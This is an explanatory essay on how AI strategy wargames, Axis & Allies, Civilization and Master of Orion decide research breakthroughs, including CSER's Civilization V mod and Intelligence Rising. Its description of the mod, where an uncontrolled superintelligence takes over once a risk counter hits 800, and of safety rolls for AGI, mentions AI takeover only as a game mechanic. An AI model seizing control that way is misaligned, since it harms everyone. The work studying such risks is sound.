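# How strategic games about AI decide research breakthroughs and capability jumps

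## What has to be decided when a player attempts research

In strategic games about artificial intelligence, people play governments, AI companies and other organisations through several imagined years of AI development. They negotiate, pass laws, spy on one another and order research. The practice descends from military wargaming, which took its modern form in Prussia in the 1820s. A father and son named von Reiswitz wrote rules for representing battlefield manoeuvres (UK Ministry of Defence, *Wargaming Handbook*, 2017). Games about AI are newer, and in 2020 Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox wrote in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that studies of AI's future had not yet used role-play.

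Many of these games are tabletop exercises, guided discussion games in which players take roles and respond to an unfolding situation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) places the format between the decision game, an hour or two of questions about a written prompt, and the full-scale wargame, which can last a week and take a year to plan.

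In wargaming, adjudication means deciding what follows from the players' actions. The person or team that does it is called the umpire, facilitator, game master or white cell. Umpires have far less evidence for ruling on an attempt to build a kind of AI that nobody has built than for ruling on a missile strike, where they can use known ranges and past battles. The ruling on the AI attempt may also affect everything that follows in the game.

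### One turn of an imagined game

Suppose a game has reached 2030, and its players include three laboratories, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder puts eight of its ten research groups and most of its chips into a new kind of AI system. Birch orders its hackers to steal whatever Alder builds. Cedar announces a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the chips.

The umpire now has to rule on whether Alder's project works and, if so, how well. A slightly better chatbot and a system that can replace Alder's research staff would both count as success, but they lead to very different games. The umpire also has to decide how long the work takes. If the system needs three turns to finish, Birch's hackers have nothing complete to steal this turn. The ruling also has to cover what Alder gives up, since chips used for the project cannot serve its customers and the eight groups have stopped their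 previous work.

A separate ruling is needed on what each player knows. Alder may have a working system and not yet realise how good it is. Birch may have copied the wrong files, and Alder may or may not have noticed the break-in. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) records a talk by Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for the US Naval War College's games. He described the job as applying rules and managing information, "what happened and who knows it". Theft makes managing information hard. Looking back on 43 games they had run, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of algorithmic secrets and of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) among the events they saw most often.

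The three orders also affect one another. If Cedar's method is real, Alder has spent more than it needed to and Birch has less reason to steal. If the umpire rules on the theft before the research, Birch gets an unfinished system whatever Alder achieves that turn.

All this has to happen quickly. In Global 14B, a large naval game Pellegrino gave as an example, players sent in an average of 683 orders per move. A schedule of two moves a day leaves the umpires about two hours. Tabletop exercises on AI are far smaller, but one facilitator may be running the whole thing while the players wait.

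### Four ways to settle it

A technology tree is a fixed chart showing which technologies a team must complete before it can attempt others. Suppose the chart places reliable long-term memory before AI that runs its own experiments. If Alder has skipped the memory work, its project to build that AI fails without a die roll.

An investment-to-probability table is a rule that turns the resources a team spends on research into a chance of success. With invented numbers, a designer might write one like this:

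| Research groups assigned | Chance of success this turn |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 8 | 77% |

These are the odds of rolling at least one six with that many dice, so a designer who writes "one die per group, any six succeeds" is using this table, perhaps without noticing. Using it means assuming that each added research group helps less than the one before. Alder's first group adds 17 percentage points to its chances and its eighth adds about 5, so the rule favours spreading staff across projects. A designer who believes that breakthroughs need a large concentrated effort would want a table that stays near zero for small teams and then climbs steeply.

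Dice only supply chance, while the tree or table determines what that chance applies to. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts dice, computer-generated numbers and look-up tables equally as sources of chance. It values chance for handling the many cases between certain failure and confident success.

The remaining method is expert judgment, in which an umpire or panel rules on the attempt from knowledge and experience. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this free adjudication. Its opposite is rigid adjudication, in which rules and data written beforehand determine the result. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire may amend or overrule the result the rules produce, and in consensual adjudication, the players and umpires agree on an outcome. Pellegrino thought that experts also follow rules, but that these are internal, come from personal experience, and vary greatly between experts.

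Most real games combine these methods, which is possible because the methods serve different purposes. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, published by the US defence information centre CSIAC, treats how much a ruling depends on the umpire and how much it depends on chance as separate dimensions. An umpire can judge that Alder has a 60 per cent chance of success and then roll dice for the result. A technology tree can involve no chance, with each box opening once a team has spent the required resources. Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise built mainly for teaching, combines a technology tree, dice and a facilitator's judgment.

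Jeff Appleget, a director of wargaming at the US Naval Postgraduate School, described the problems with each method at the forum that Burns and colleagues record. Dice remove ambiguity, but players may find them inappropriately random. Results tables look less arbitrary but soon become so complicated that someone has to explain them. An expert panel that cannot agree quickly can ruin the game's schedule, and Appleget advised testing the panel in a rehearsal before the real game.

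### Possible, when, and who first

Research involves uncertainty about whether a technology is possible, when it will arrive, and who will get it first. A single die roll tends not to separate these three questions.

If a project has a 30 per cent chance of success each turn, the chance of at least one success in $n$ turns is $1-(1-0.3)^n$, which passes 97 per cent by the tenth turn. The rule therefore assumes that the breakthrough is possible and leaves only its timing uncertain. A technology tree makes the same assumption about every technology on it.

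An umpire who wants players to be unsure whether a technology is possible can decide it with one secret roll before play begins. If the roll has a 60 per cent chance of making the technology possible, and each turn's attempt then has a 30 per cent chance of success, ten turns of attempts will succeed only 58 per cent of the time. After five failures, a player who reasons carefully should lower the estimate that the technology is possible from 60 per cent to about 20. Under the plain rule, the player learns nothing from five failures, because the sixth attempt still has a 30 per cent chance. Only the version with the secret roll makes players decide when to abandon a line of work, as real laboratories must.

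If a second team, Birch, works on the same project with a 15 per cent chance per turn against Alder's 30, Alder finishes first about 63 per cent of the time and Birch about 26 per cent. In the remaining 11 per cent, they finish in the same turn. These figures assume that the two efforts are independent, which is doubtful. Published papers, staff who change employer and successful theft all link one laboratory's progress to another's, and a game with separate rolls for each team leaves out those links unless the umpire adds them.

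### What the game is for

Which odds are acceptable depends on the purpose of the game. In 1966, Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers to pick one main aim, which was to give commanders either experience of making decisions or information to base decisions on. NATO's wargaming handbook makes the same distinction between using a game to teach players through the decisions they make and using it to learn from those decisions.

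A teaching game can set the chance of a breakthrough at one in two so that the class reaches the consequences quickly. The number doesn't have to be realistic, because the students are there to practise bargaining and crisis management after the breakthrough. In a game meant to inform policy, the same number would mislead. If advanced AI arrives by 2030 in half the runs and the organisers present this as a finding, the minister who reads it is only reading the designer's assumption. The UK Ministry of Defence warns against letting presumed answers into the design of analytical games for this reason. NATO also urges caution about rules borrowed from commercial board games, whose designers aim for fun and fairness and may have little analysis behind their numbers.

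Even in a teaching game, a student who sees superhuman AI arrive on schedule in every session may leave with a view about its timing that no instructor meant to teach.

Expert debate seems a better way to decide AI breakthroughs than rigid rules, even in policy games. CICDE's *Wargaming Handbook*, a French military guide, pairs analysis with rigid rules, algorithms and the most realistic data possible, which leaves no need for an umpire's ruling. But Jeremy Sepinsky, lead wargame designer at the American research organisation CNA, argued at the forum described by Burns and colleagues that debate among experts suits future technology, because nobody knows the parameters that a model would need. Without data, designers have to invent the odds, so a rigid rule still reflects somebody's opinion, and players find it harder to argue with.

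At the same event, Philip Dupree of the US Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory suggested a way to handle this. A game needs only plausible outcomes to explore an unfamiliar problem, but it needs probable ones to compare options, and still more detail to support a firm recommendation. By that standard, a policy game with guessed odds can support claims about how officials behaved once a rival pulled ahead, but not about how likely the rival was to pull ahead. Designers can also avoid setting odds by making the breakthrough a premise, as the research institute RAND does with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its Day After AGI exercises.

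### Jumps, shortages and surprises

Research rules differ in how they handle jumps in progress, shortages of compute, and players who claim something the designers never modelled.

A capability jump is a gain in what AI can do that is much larger than the previous trend implied for the same period. If the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling every six months, another doubling in the next six months continues the trend, while a twentyfold increase is a jump. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) argues that past trends are a poor guide here because progress may be non-linear or discontinuous, and may feed back on itself as AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

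A tree that lets each team advance only one box per turn rules out capability jumps. A table of success odds allows them only if the designer adds a second roll for the size of the gain. A human umpire can declare a jump at any time, but may be reluctant to. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that umpires sometimes moderate results towards the average, which can hide how exposed a plan is to bad luck. Turn length also matters. In the early free-form games that Avin and colleagues describe, a turn stood for one or two years, so an eight-month takeoff would begin and end within a single turn, before any rival could respond.

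Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity available for training and running AI. A shortage can make a breakthrough less likely, delay it, or leave a laboratory with a highly capable system that it can run in only a few copies. These effects would usually need different rules, and a game that does not count chips cannot show any of them. A British wargame from 1905 shows the value of counting resources. Major General Grierson ran it for five months to simulate a war between Germany and France. Planners had expected 42 vessels to ship the army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game only 22 were operating by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days.

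Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress in their games without stopping it. This is weak evidence about the real world because the people who ruled on the disruptions had also helped design the rules, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

The last question, which Cedar raised, is whether to allow an idea that the designers didn't think of. Cedar's cheaper method is not on the tree or in the table. An umpire who refuses the claim keeps the model intact but teaches the players that only ideas the designers thought of can work. History is a reason not to refuse. Admiral Nimitz told the US Naval War College in 1950 that its students had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks.

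Accepting the claim is also risky, because Cedar's player benefits from it. In a matrix game, where players argue for their proposed actions, Cedar would have to give specific reasons why the method should work, the other teams would object, and the umpire would rule after a short debate. This makes the reasoning open to challenge, but it also rewards people who argue well, and few people at the table may know enough about training AI systems to tell whether a confident argument is sound. Appleget worried that, without a strong facilitator, the loudest person would decide the outcome of games that run on consensus.

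## Research rules in commercial strategy games

Designers of games about AI could borrow research rules from commercial strategy games, which have had them for decades. Three well-known series handle research very differently. Axis & Allies uses dice, Civilization uses steady accumulation, and Master of Orion has players accumulate funding until they earn a chance of success each turn.

### Buying dice in Axis & Allies

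In Axis & Allies, a board game about the Second World War, players can spend the income from their territories on armies, fleets and weapons research. Each research die costs 5 units of the game's money. The player rolls all the dice together and gets a breakthrough if any of them shows a six.

The odds are easiest to work out from the failures. One die misses with probability 5/6. The dice are independent, so $n$ dice all miss with probability $(5/6)^n$, and the chance of at least one six is

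$$P(n) = 1-\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^n$$

The chance of success rises from 17 per cent with one die to 42 per cent with three, 60 per cent with five and 84 per cent with ten, but it never reaches 100 per cent.

Editions differ on what happens after a miss. In the Classic and Revised editions, the player loses the money and must buy new dice to try again next turn. In *The Research & Development Rule*, a discussion among players, one asks whether anyone thinks research is worth paying for, and another replies that it only makes sense for someone who is losing and needs a long shot. The Anniversary Edition replaced purchased dice with researcher tokens. Each token gives one roll per turn, and the player keeps the tokens until a six comes up.

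This small change greatly increases the number of dice a player rolls over time. Suppose a player buys one die or one token every turn. Under the older rule, the player has rolled $t$ dice after $t$ turns. With tokens, the player rolls one die on the first turn, two on the second and so on, for a total of $t(t+1)/2$ dice.

| Turn | Chance of a breakthrough so far, spending lost | Chance so far, spending carried over |
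|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 31% | 42% |
| 3 | 42% | 67% |
| 4 | 52% | 84% |
| 5 | 60% | 94% |

With tokens, the average wait falls from six turns to three, and the average cost from 30 to 15. *Comparison of tech rolls*, which reports results from a small program a player wrote to compare the editions, found the same pattern for two breakthroughs. With tokens, they came earlier, cost less and fell within a narrower range of turns. Under the older rule, some runs still had not produced the second breakthrough around turn 20.

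The older rule also makes faster research more expensive. A player who buys one die a turn spends 30 on average before rolling a six. Buying five dice a turn raises the average to about 42, because a turn with two or three sixes still yields only one breakthrough, at least as players in *Reasearch* understood the rules. This seems a fair model of a crash programme, which produces results sooner but wastes some money. Under the token rule, waiting costs almost nothing, since a player can buy one researcher for 5 and wait for the breakthrough.

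The right rule for a game about AI depends on the resource. The chip time used in a failed training run is gone, but the staff who ran it still work at the laboratory the next year and have probably learned something. A designer could therefore remove compute after a failed roll and let researchers carry over. The Anniversary Edition's other rule, that a player discards every token after a success, is harder to defend for AI, because a laboratory would lose its whole research team when it made a breakthrough. Together with the limit of one breakthrough per roll, this rule also prevents a capability jump, because the successful player starts the next project with no tokens.

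Rules also differ on when a new weapon takes effect. In some editions it works immediately, so a player can discover it and attack with it before anyone else has a turn. One set of revised rules delays it until the end of the turn. Designers of an AI game must make the same choice, which determines whether rivals can act between a laboratory's breakthrough and its first use.

Not every later edition kept the token rule. Players in *Are Tech Dice back to only one roll per 5 IPCs spent?* read a newer rulebook and concluded that failed dice were lost again. Some regretted the change because they thought the tokens had encouraged more research.

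### Certain arrival in Civilization

Players usually trace the technology tree to Civilization, a board game that Francis Tresham published in 1980. Sid Meier's 1991 computer game of the same name made the idea familiar. *Master of Orion* (2020), an essay on the history of space-conquest games, traces strategy games about empires back further, to Diplomacy, a 1959 board game in which players negotiate and move armies but do no research.

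In the Civilization computer games, cities produce research points each turn. Each technology requires a set number of points and certain earlier technologies. The player picks an available technology, and points add up until they reach the required number. If a technology requires $C$ points and the player produces $r$ points a turn, it arrives after $C/r$ turns, rounded up. Research can't fail, so a technology that requires 200 points always takes five turns at 40 points a turn.

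The screen usually shows when a discovery will arrive. Quicksilver's *Technology System Overview*, a design document for a later space game, describes the usual display in games of this kind as a beaker or test tube that fills up, with a note that the discovery is "4 turns" away. The player can plan around that date, and a rival who learns it can plan to attack first.

Under this rule, unlike with dice, the eighth research group helps as much as the first, and doubling the points halves the wait. A player who loses half the research points waits twice as long but suffers no other penalty, which is too mild for AI. If a training run needs 100,000 chips working together, a laboratory with 10,000 may not be able to do it in ten times as long, because by then the chips will be out of date and a competitor will have finished. A designer who uses the rule for AI would need to add a minimum amount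 of compute below which a project makes no progress.

Civilization contains the kind of feedback loop that worries people about AI. The Writing technology lets a player build libraries, which produce more research points and so bring the next technology sooner. The designers offset this by making later technologies require more research points, so that the game keeps a fairly even pace. A designer who copies these research requirements along with the technology tree therefore also limits capability jumps, perhaps unintentionally.

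### Paying for a chance in Master of Orion

In *Master of Orion*, a 1993 computer game about conquering a galaxy, research depends on chance as well as accumulated points. According to the game's manual (Barcia, 1993), research has six fields, including computers and propulsion, and each device has a level from 1 to 50. The player must first accumulate a base number of points, which is the square of the device's level multiplied by a factor for the difficulty setting. With a factor of 1, a level-10 device requires 100 points and a level-40 device requires 1,600.

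Once the points put into a device reach its base cost, every further 2 per cent of that cost adds one percentage point to the chance of a breakthrough that turn. In Barcia's example, a player who has put 150 points into a device with a base cost of 100 has a 25 per cent chance.

Suppose that player's total had grown by 10 points a turn after the first 100. The chance would be 5 per cent on the first turn, 10 per cent on the second, 15 per cent on the third and so on. Statisticians call this figure a hazard rate, meaning the chance that an event happens in a given turn if it has not happened before. The chance that the device has arrived by turn $k$ is

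$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-0.05i)$$

which comes to 27 per cent by the third turn, 56 per cent by the fifth and 88 per cent by the eighth. Nobody can name the turn, but very long delays are rare, and the chance reaches 100 per cent once the total is three times the base cost. In the older Axis & Allies rule, a player who buys the same number of dice each turn faces a flat hazard rate. Ten failures in a row leave that player no closer to success.

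Research may be slower in the game itself than the manual's rule implies. In *MOO1 early tech*, a player who tracked the numbers saw the chance of a breakthrough rise by one percentage point for every 4 per cent of the base cost, and another player reported the same figure in *Got a question on MOO1*. At that rate, the chance of success by the fifth turn is 33 per cent, compared with 56 per cent under the manual's rule, so a designer who copied the manual would get faster research than Master of Orion's players did. The sequel kept chance-based breakthroughs and, according to StrategyWiki's *How research really works*, shows players the percentage once they have met the base cost.

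Barcia also wanted to discourage crash funding. Each year the player earns "interest" on the points already invested, equal to 15 per cent of the total or to that year's payment, whichever is lower. With a base cost of 100, a player who pays 10 points a year covers it in the seventh year, after paying 70. Covering it in a single year takes at least 87. Slow, steady funding therefore requires fewer points overall. The rule fits research that depends on people learning from earlier work, but fits less well where the main thing missing is a large enough computer.

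Of the three games, Master of Orion has the most useful rule for shortages. Each turn that a field has no funding, the player has no chance of a breakthrough in it and loses 10 per cent of the points already invested. If the loss is calculated on the remaining points, five turns without funding remove about 40 per cent of the investment. An AI game could use this rule for a laboratory that loses its chip supply, since staff leave and half-finished code becomes outdated. The laboratory's losses would then start small and grow with the length of the interruption.

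Capability jumps in Master of Orion mostly come from outside the research rules. In one random event that Barcia lists, a player discovers an ancient derelict ship with superior weapons and force fields, and gains a sudden advance without funding the research. Another event, a computer virus, destroys years of unfinished research in one field but does not affect completed devices.

### A shared risk counter

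The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge studies threats to human survival. Its researchers made Superintelligence, a modification of Civilization V that adds advanced AI to the end of the game's technology tree. Shai Shapira developed it and Avin managed the project.

Civilization V normally lets a player win through science by launching a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* describes a modified game in which the player must instead accumulate a set number of AI research points, which come from research centres and certain other buildings. Every player's research centres also raise a shared risk counter. If the counter reaches 800, an uncontrolled superintelligence takes over and everybody loses. Safety centres slow the counter. Militarised AI technology strengthens a player's army and adds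 to the risk.

Each player has a separate research total, but all players share the danger. Suppose four players have five research centres each, every centre adds one point a turn to the counter, and a player with five centres needs 60 turns to finish the research.

- With twenty centres on the map, the counter reaches 800 on turn 40 and all four players lose.
- If one player doubles to ten centres, that player finishes on turn 30. The counter, rising by 25 a turn, would not have reached 800 until turn 32, so the player who rushed wins.
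- If all four double, the counter reaches 800 on turn 20, before anyone finishes.
- If the players keep five centres each and build enough safety centres to halve the counter's rise, they have 80 turns and can finish in 60.

A player does best by rushing, even though this is the worst choice for the group. Safety centres work, but a player who pays for them also protects the other three. To help with this problem, the modification lets players negotiate AI treaties, according to civictech.guide, and pay the game's small independent city states to build safety labs, according to The Verge.

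The dilemma depends on having close rivals. The Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer found the difficulty level a little too easy and was soon too far ahead to be tempted by militarised AI. The reviewer could also wait for safety centres before building more research centres. A designer who wants players to feel the pressure of a race has to keep the race close, so the catch-up rules matter as much as the risk counter.

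The reviewer thought the modification was right to make AI research available well before the technology for making it safe. The main complaint was that players know catastrophe will strike when the counter reaches 800, so a player at 790 can stop in time, whereas much of the real danger comes from not knowing the limit. The reviewer admitted that a long game that might end without warning would not be much fun.

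Mike Cook, who created the game-designing program Angelina, had a different objection. *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), an online discussion, quotes his criticism that rogue AI in the modification always arrives unless the players avert it, when it should only have some chance of happening. Cook is right about the rule, because a player who builds research centres and no safety centres will reach 800 if the game goes on long enough. The modification therefore doesn't allow for the possibility that advanced AI turns out to be safe without much effort.

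A secret threshold would deal with both complaints. At the start of each game, the computer could draw a number between 400 and 1,200 or, in a third of games, set no threshold. Players would then have to decide how much risk to accept without knowing where the threshold was, or whether there was one. A tabletop version could hide the result in a sealed envelope.

Avin told MIT Technology Review that the team wanted to test its own understanding of the risk by putting the concepts into a simulated world, and to see how players would respond. The modification seems better suited to these aims than to estimating danger, because its designers chose the figure of 800 themselves.

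### Known destinations, a fixed order and no dead ends

A technology tree assumes that everyone knows what there is to discover. In Civilization V, a player in the Bronze Age can open the chart and look up technologies thousands of years away. The tree also assumes that discoveries come in a fixed order, and that every project succeeds once a player has put enough resources into it.

Real research has none of these properties. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays by accident in 1895 while experimenting with cathode rays. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory behind them, although a technology tree would put the theory first. Alchemists spent lifetimes trying to turn lead into gold by chemical means, and no amount of funding would have helped them. Avin notes that the history of AI shows how badly people predict which tasks will be easy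 for a machine and which will be hard. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to decide the order of technologies in a game.

Civilization's designers could draw most of their technology tree with hindsight, but a designer of an AI game has to draw one before the technologies exist. The tree gives players information that no real laboratory has. If "reliable long-term memory" comes directly before "AI that runs its own experiments", every team knows which problem to work on next. No team can get ahead by betting on a route that the others consider hopeless, and none needs a second project in case the first fails.

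Trees are still useful because people with no technical background can read one in a minute and start planning, which matters when a session lasts an afternoon. The assumptions also do less harm over short periods, because laboratories often know what their next improvement should be.

Designers of commercial games have loosened the assumptions in several ways. Master of Orion randomises the technology tree. Each field has ten tiers of five levels, and a player must research at least one technology in a tier to open the next, but only a few of the hundreds of technologies are certain to appear in every game, according to StrategyWiki. Barcia's manual includes a question from a player who could research fuel cells with a range of 5 but had never been offered the ones with a range of 4. Chance partly determines what scientists can work on, according to the manual, and the player may have to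 get a missing device by spying, trading or conquest. A plan memorised from the last game is therefore of limited use. A player may also skip a step entirely, which is a small jump in capability.

Quicksilver planned to hide research progress from players in Master of Orion III, and its pre-release document listed opacity as a key concept. Nobody would know exactly how close a project was to completion, and a player who asked the scientists would get a vague answer. In an AI game, a facilitator can do this by telling a team that its researchers are "fairly optimistic" and keeping the real number private. In the editions of Axis & Allies where chance selects the new weapon, players pay for research without knowing what they will get.

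These rules make the route, the date or the result uncertain, but they leave out dead ends. Players never spend research points on a technology missing from Master of Orion's tree, because the game doesn't offer it. To create a dead end, a designer would have to let players fund a project that can never succeed, using something like the secret roll described earlier. Complaints about lost research dice in Axis & Allies suggest that commercial designers have a good reason to avoid this, since people who pay for a game expect their effort to lead somewhere. Officials rehearsing an AI crisis can tolerate more frustration, and learning when to abandon a project may be part of the purpose of their exercise.

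Players can add ideas that the designers never thought of more easily to a board game than to a computer game. Axis & Allies players rewrite the research rules whenever the group agrees. One house rule keeps a project going if the dice show neither a success nor an outright failure, and another lets players choose a weapon and add up their rolls towards it. In contrast, a Civilization V player who wanted to build a superintelligence could not attempt it until Shapira reprogrammed the game. Avin accepts that video games let people explore many combinations of technology, diplomacy and resources, but argues that they fall short of letting people imagine the future together, which he thinks role-play can do. Intelligence Rising grew out of that argument.

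## Intelligence Rising: a technology tree, dice and a facilitator

Intelligence Rising began without any research rules. In July 2017, Avin visited the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, and role-played the coming years of AI with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who worked there. The session "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, an account of the game's history. Over the next two years, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the exercise through more than 30 events, with groups of 3 to 70 people.

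### Free play

In the early games, players picked their own roles and could attempt anything. Someone playing the head of a laboratory might announce a research project, and the facilitator decided the outcome, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. Avin and colleagues acknowledged that the results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", their own understanding of how AI and politics work. Avin and colleagues tried to keep that understanding accurate by following AI research closely. At the end of a game, the facilitator revealed what had stayed hidden and asked players to record any rulings they disagreed with.

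In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. At the end, set in 2035, unemployment was 17.1 per cent and China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. AGI existed, but sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. Since the facilitator had determined the technological progress, the result doesn't show whether AGI arrived because of what the presidents did or because the facilitator found the date believable.

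CSER's reasons for writing rules are that they made the experience more consistent, let a wider range of people take part fully, and reduced the expertise needed to run a session. Avin and colleagues had also found it hard to see patterns across free-form games. Written rules give every game the same odds, though they can't make those odds realistic, so a difference between two games is more likely to come from the players or from luck.

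A five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019 produced the first complete set of rules. The four teams were the US government, the Chinese government, Google's parent company Alphabet, and the Chinese technology company Tencent. The designers had tried many other roles in the free-form games. Actors who neither did advanced AI research nor governed it had little to do and rarely affected the outcome, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite to defend the small cast. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the facilitator decided how much each actor could change in those games, and a facilitator who thought small firms unimportant would have given them little influence.

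### One turn under the rules

A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour to play. Most games last between four and six turns.

Teams first negotiate with one another, then each chooses two open-ended policy actions. A government might pass a law or move troops, a company might recruit abroad, and either might hack a rival. The facilitator keeps four scores for each team, for military strength ("hard power"), influence ("soft power"), hacking ability ("cyber power") and money, and uses them to work out whether an action succeeds. The designers limited teams to two actions so that they would have to ration their attention, as real leaders do. At least one of the two must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for players.

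Each team also assigns its talent, the units of research staff it controls. Talent can go into basic research, which opens new parts of the technology tree, or into products and capabilities based on technologies already open. A team can do this work publicly or in secret. It must assign every unit every turn, so a team that wants to slow down has to put its researchers into safety research or products.

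Each team commits to its choices before learning what the others chose. The facilitator then resolves all the choices together, reports the results of secret work privately, and narrates the rest as events in the world.

To resolve a research project, the facilitator first checks the tree. If an earlier technology is missing, the project can't go ahead. Otherwise the team rolls one six-sided die for each unit of talent on the project. In the slides, a 5 or 6 counts as a success when the facilitator resolves actions. The slides give no separate threshold for research, so the odds below assume the same one.

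The middle column also assumes that one success is enough. It uses the Axis & Allies formula, with a 2/3 chance of a miss on each die instead of 5/6. The right-hand column shows a stricter rule that a designer might add for harder projects.

| Units of talent on the project | Chance if one success is enough | Chance if the project needs two successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
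| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 6 | 91% | 65% |
| 8 | 96% | 80% |

If a project needs only one success, a team with eight units should usually split them. Four units on each of two projects give each an 80 per cent chance, while all eight on one project give it a 96 per cent chance. If a project needs two successes, splitting the team gains almost nothing, because all eight units on one project have an 80 per cent chance and four units on each of two projects have a 41 per cent chance per project. A designer who believes that the most advanced systems require a concentrated effort could require one success at the bottom of the tree and two or three at the top.

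Success also changes a team's scores. On the sample cards in the slides, inventing a general language model adds one unit of talent. A product that continues a user's text adds one to the budget, and automated propaganda adds one to soft power.

The extra unit of talent works like a small dose of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. A team that goes from three dice to four raises its chance of the next breakthrough from 70 to 80 per cent. But each further die adds less than the one before, and a team completes the same project however many dice it rolls. The feedback loop therefore weakens as a team grows, whereas a takeoff would require it to hold steady or strengthen.

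### From a branching tree to two lanes

The 2019 tree was a left-to-right chart of boxes, each with its own products and capabilities. The number of options grew quickly during play, and some players couldn't cope. Avin and colleagues saw them choose at random, settle for the first acceptable project, or pursue a single distant technology.

The designers attributed some of this to the rules but suspected that real decision-makers could face the same problem, especially if AI speeds up its own development. They may be right, but a laboratory director has staff to compare the options and months to decide. The slides allow players ten minutes for the first round, including time to get into character and work out a strategy.

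The game moved online because of the pandemic, and online testing began in April 2020. The designers cut the technology tree to two lanes. One covers language and world modelling, and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) in increasingly complex environments. Each lane progresses through numbered levels.

At the fourth and highest level, basic research leads to two possible systems. One is AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, a broad collection of specialised systems with no single agent in charge. The designers call both radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

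Two lanes are much easier to take in, but they leave teams even less choice of route than the branching tree did.

The levels also limit capability jumps. Teams assign talent before anyone rolls, so a team that completes one level can't start on the next until the following turn, two years later. Suppose the route to AGI takes four projects, done one after another, each needing one success. A team then needs at least four turns, however much talent it has. With four units of talent on each project, it has a 41 per cent chance of finishing in four turns and a 90 per cent chance of finishing within six. With two units, the chances are 10 and 45 per cent.

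The facilitator can get around this limit by announcing that someone outside the teams has made a breakthrough. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention such independent discoveries as one way advanced research becomes available late in a game. Whether a jump happens therefore depends on the facilitator, not on the players' investment.

In the online version, a team wins if one of its four scores stays at least three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if a team develops either system without sufficient safety measures. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and often drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, partly because new AI products cause problems that nobody deals with.

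Global stability works much like the shared risk counter in CSER's modification of Civilization V, since players know the point at which disaster occurs and can stop short of it. The danger from AGI and CAIS, the most advanced AI in the game, is less predictable. After a team succeeds in building either one, it makes a separate roll to determine whether the system is safe. Researching safety beforehand improves the odds, but even a careful team can't be certain of the result. This addresses Cook's complaint that rogue AI always arrives in the modification unless players prevent it.

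### An attack that took away dice

In one online game facilitated by Gruetzemacher, the US team spent three turns, or six years in the game, negotiating an agreement with China, Alphabet and Tencent to stop most research into new capabilities and work on safety. Meanwhile, China secretly built up its cyber power. Its dice rolls failed in the first two rounds, but it had committed so much to the effort that it still gained a large advantage over time.

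When China came close to winning through cyber power, the US team told Alphabet that it would ignore the company developing cyber weapons in breach of the agreement. Alphabet went further and openly researched human-level decision-making, which made AGI available as a project. Alphabet's player had expected this research to produce AGI directly, but then learned that it would take one more step.

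That step gave China time to respond. China spent 3 points of hard power and 7 of cyber power to attack Alphabet's headquarters and servers, which left the company with one unit of talent. Alphabet rolled one die for AGI and failed.

If Alphabet had held six units before the attack, and a 5 or 6 counted as success, the attack cut its chance of success from 91 per cent to 33. If only a 6 counted, the chance fell from 67 per cent to 17. Alphabet kept everything it had discovered but was less able to use it, which seems a reasonable way to represent the loss of staff and servers.

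The order of events was crucial. Alphabet would have had all its dice if the facilitator had let it roll before the attack took effect. If the rules had made AGI available as soon as the earlier research succeeded, China would have had no chance to attack.

With a threshold of 5, Alphabet would have succeeded one time in three after the same attack, and the players would have come away with a different story. This game therefore does not show that a military strike can stop an AGI project. Teams usually play a game like this once, so they see only one of the results that the rules allow.

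The facilitator's rulings influenced the game at least as much as that die. The facilitator ruled that companies nobody was playing would continue to develop new capabilities despite the agreement. This made the agreement less valuable and gave Alphabet a reason to break it, since another company might otherwise build transformative AI first. When the US team later offered to submit to China to calm the crisis, the facilitator gave the offer a very low chance of success, and it failed.

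Alphabet's player wanted to hide the decision-making research but didn't understand how secret actions worked, and it was too late once the company had publicly assigned its talent. The facilitator later thought that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the project from the US government. He would have let dice decide whether it succeeded if the move hadn't surprised him.

The United States answered the attack with nuclear weapons, but China kept its cyber advantage, which gave it control. China then pursued CAIS and spent years checking that it was safe before fully deploying it. The facilitator rolled a ten-sided die, and the system turned out to be safe.

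### Evidence from 43 games

Most of what is known about how these rules work in practice comes from the people who wrote them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues examined 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Their evidence is the reflections of three facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, who ran 20, 19 and 15 of the games respectively, some of them together.

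After each game, the facilitator was supposed to complete a form describing what happened and how prominent eleven themes were, including espionage and competition for research staff. Forms exist for 17 of the 43 games. The facilitator also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games, and the rest of the evidence comes from memory.

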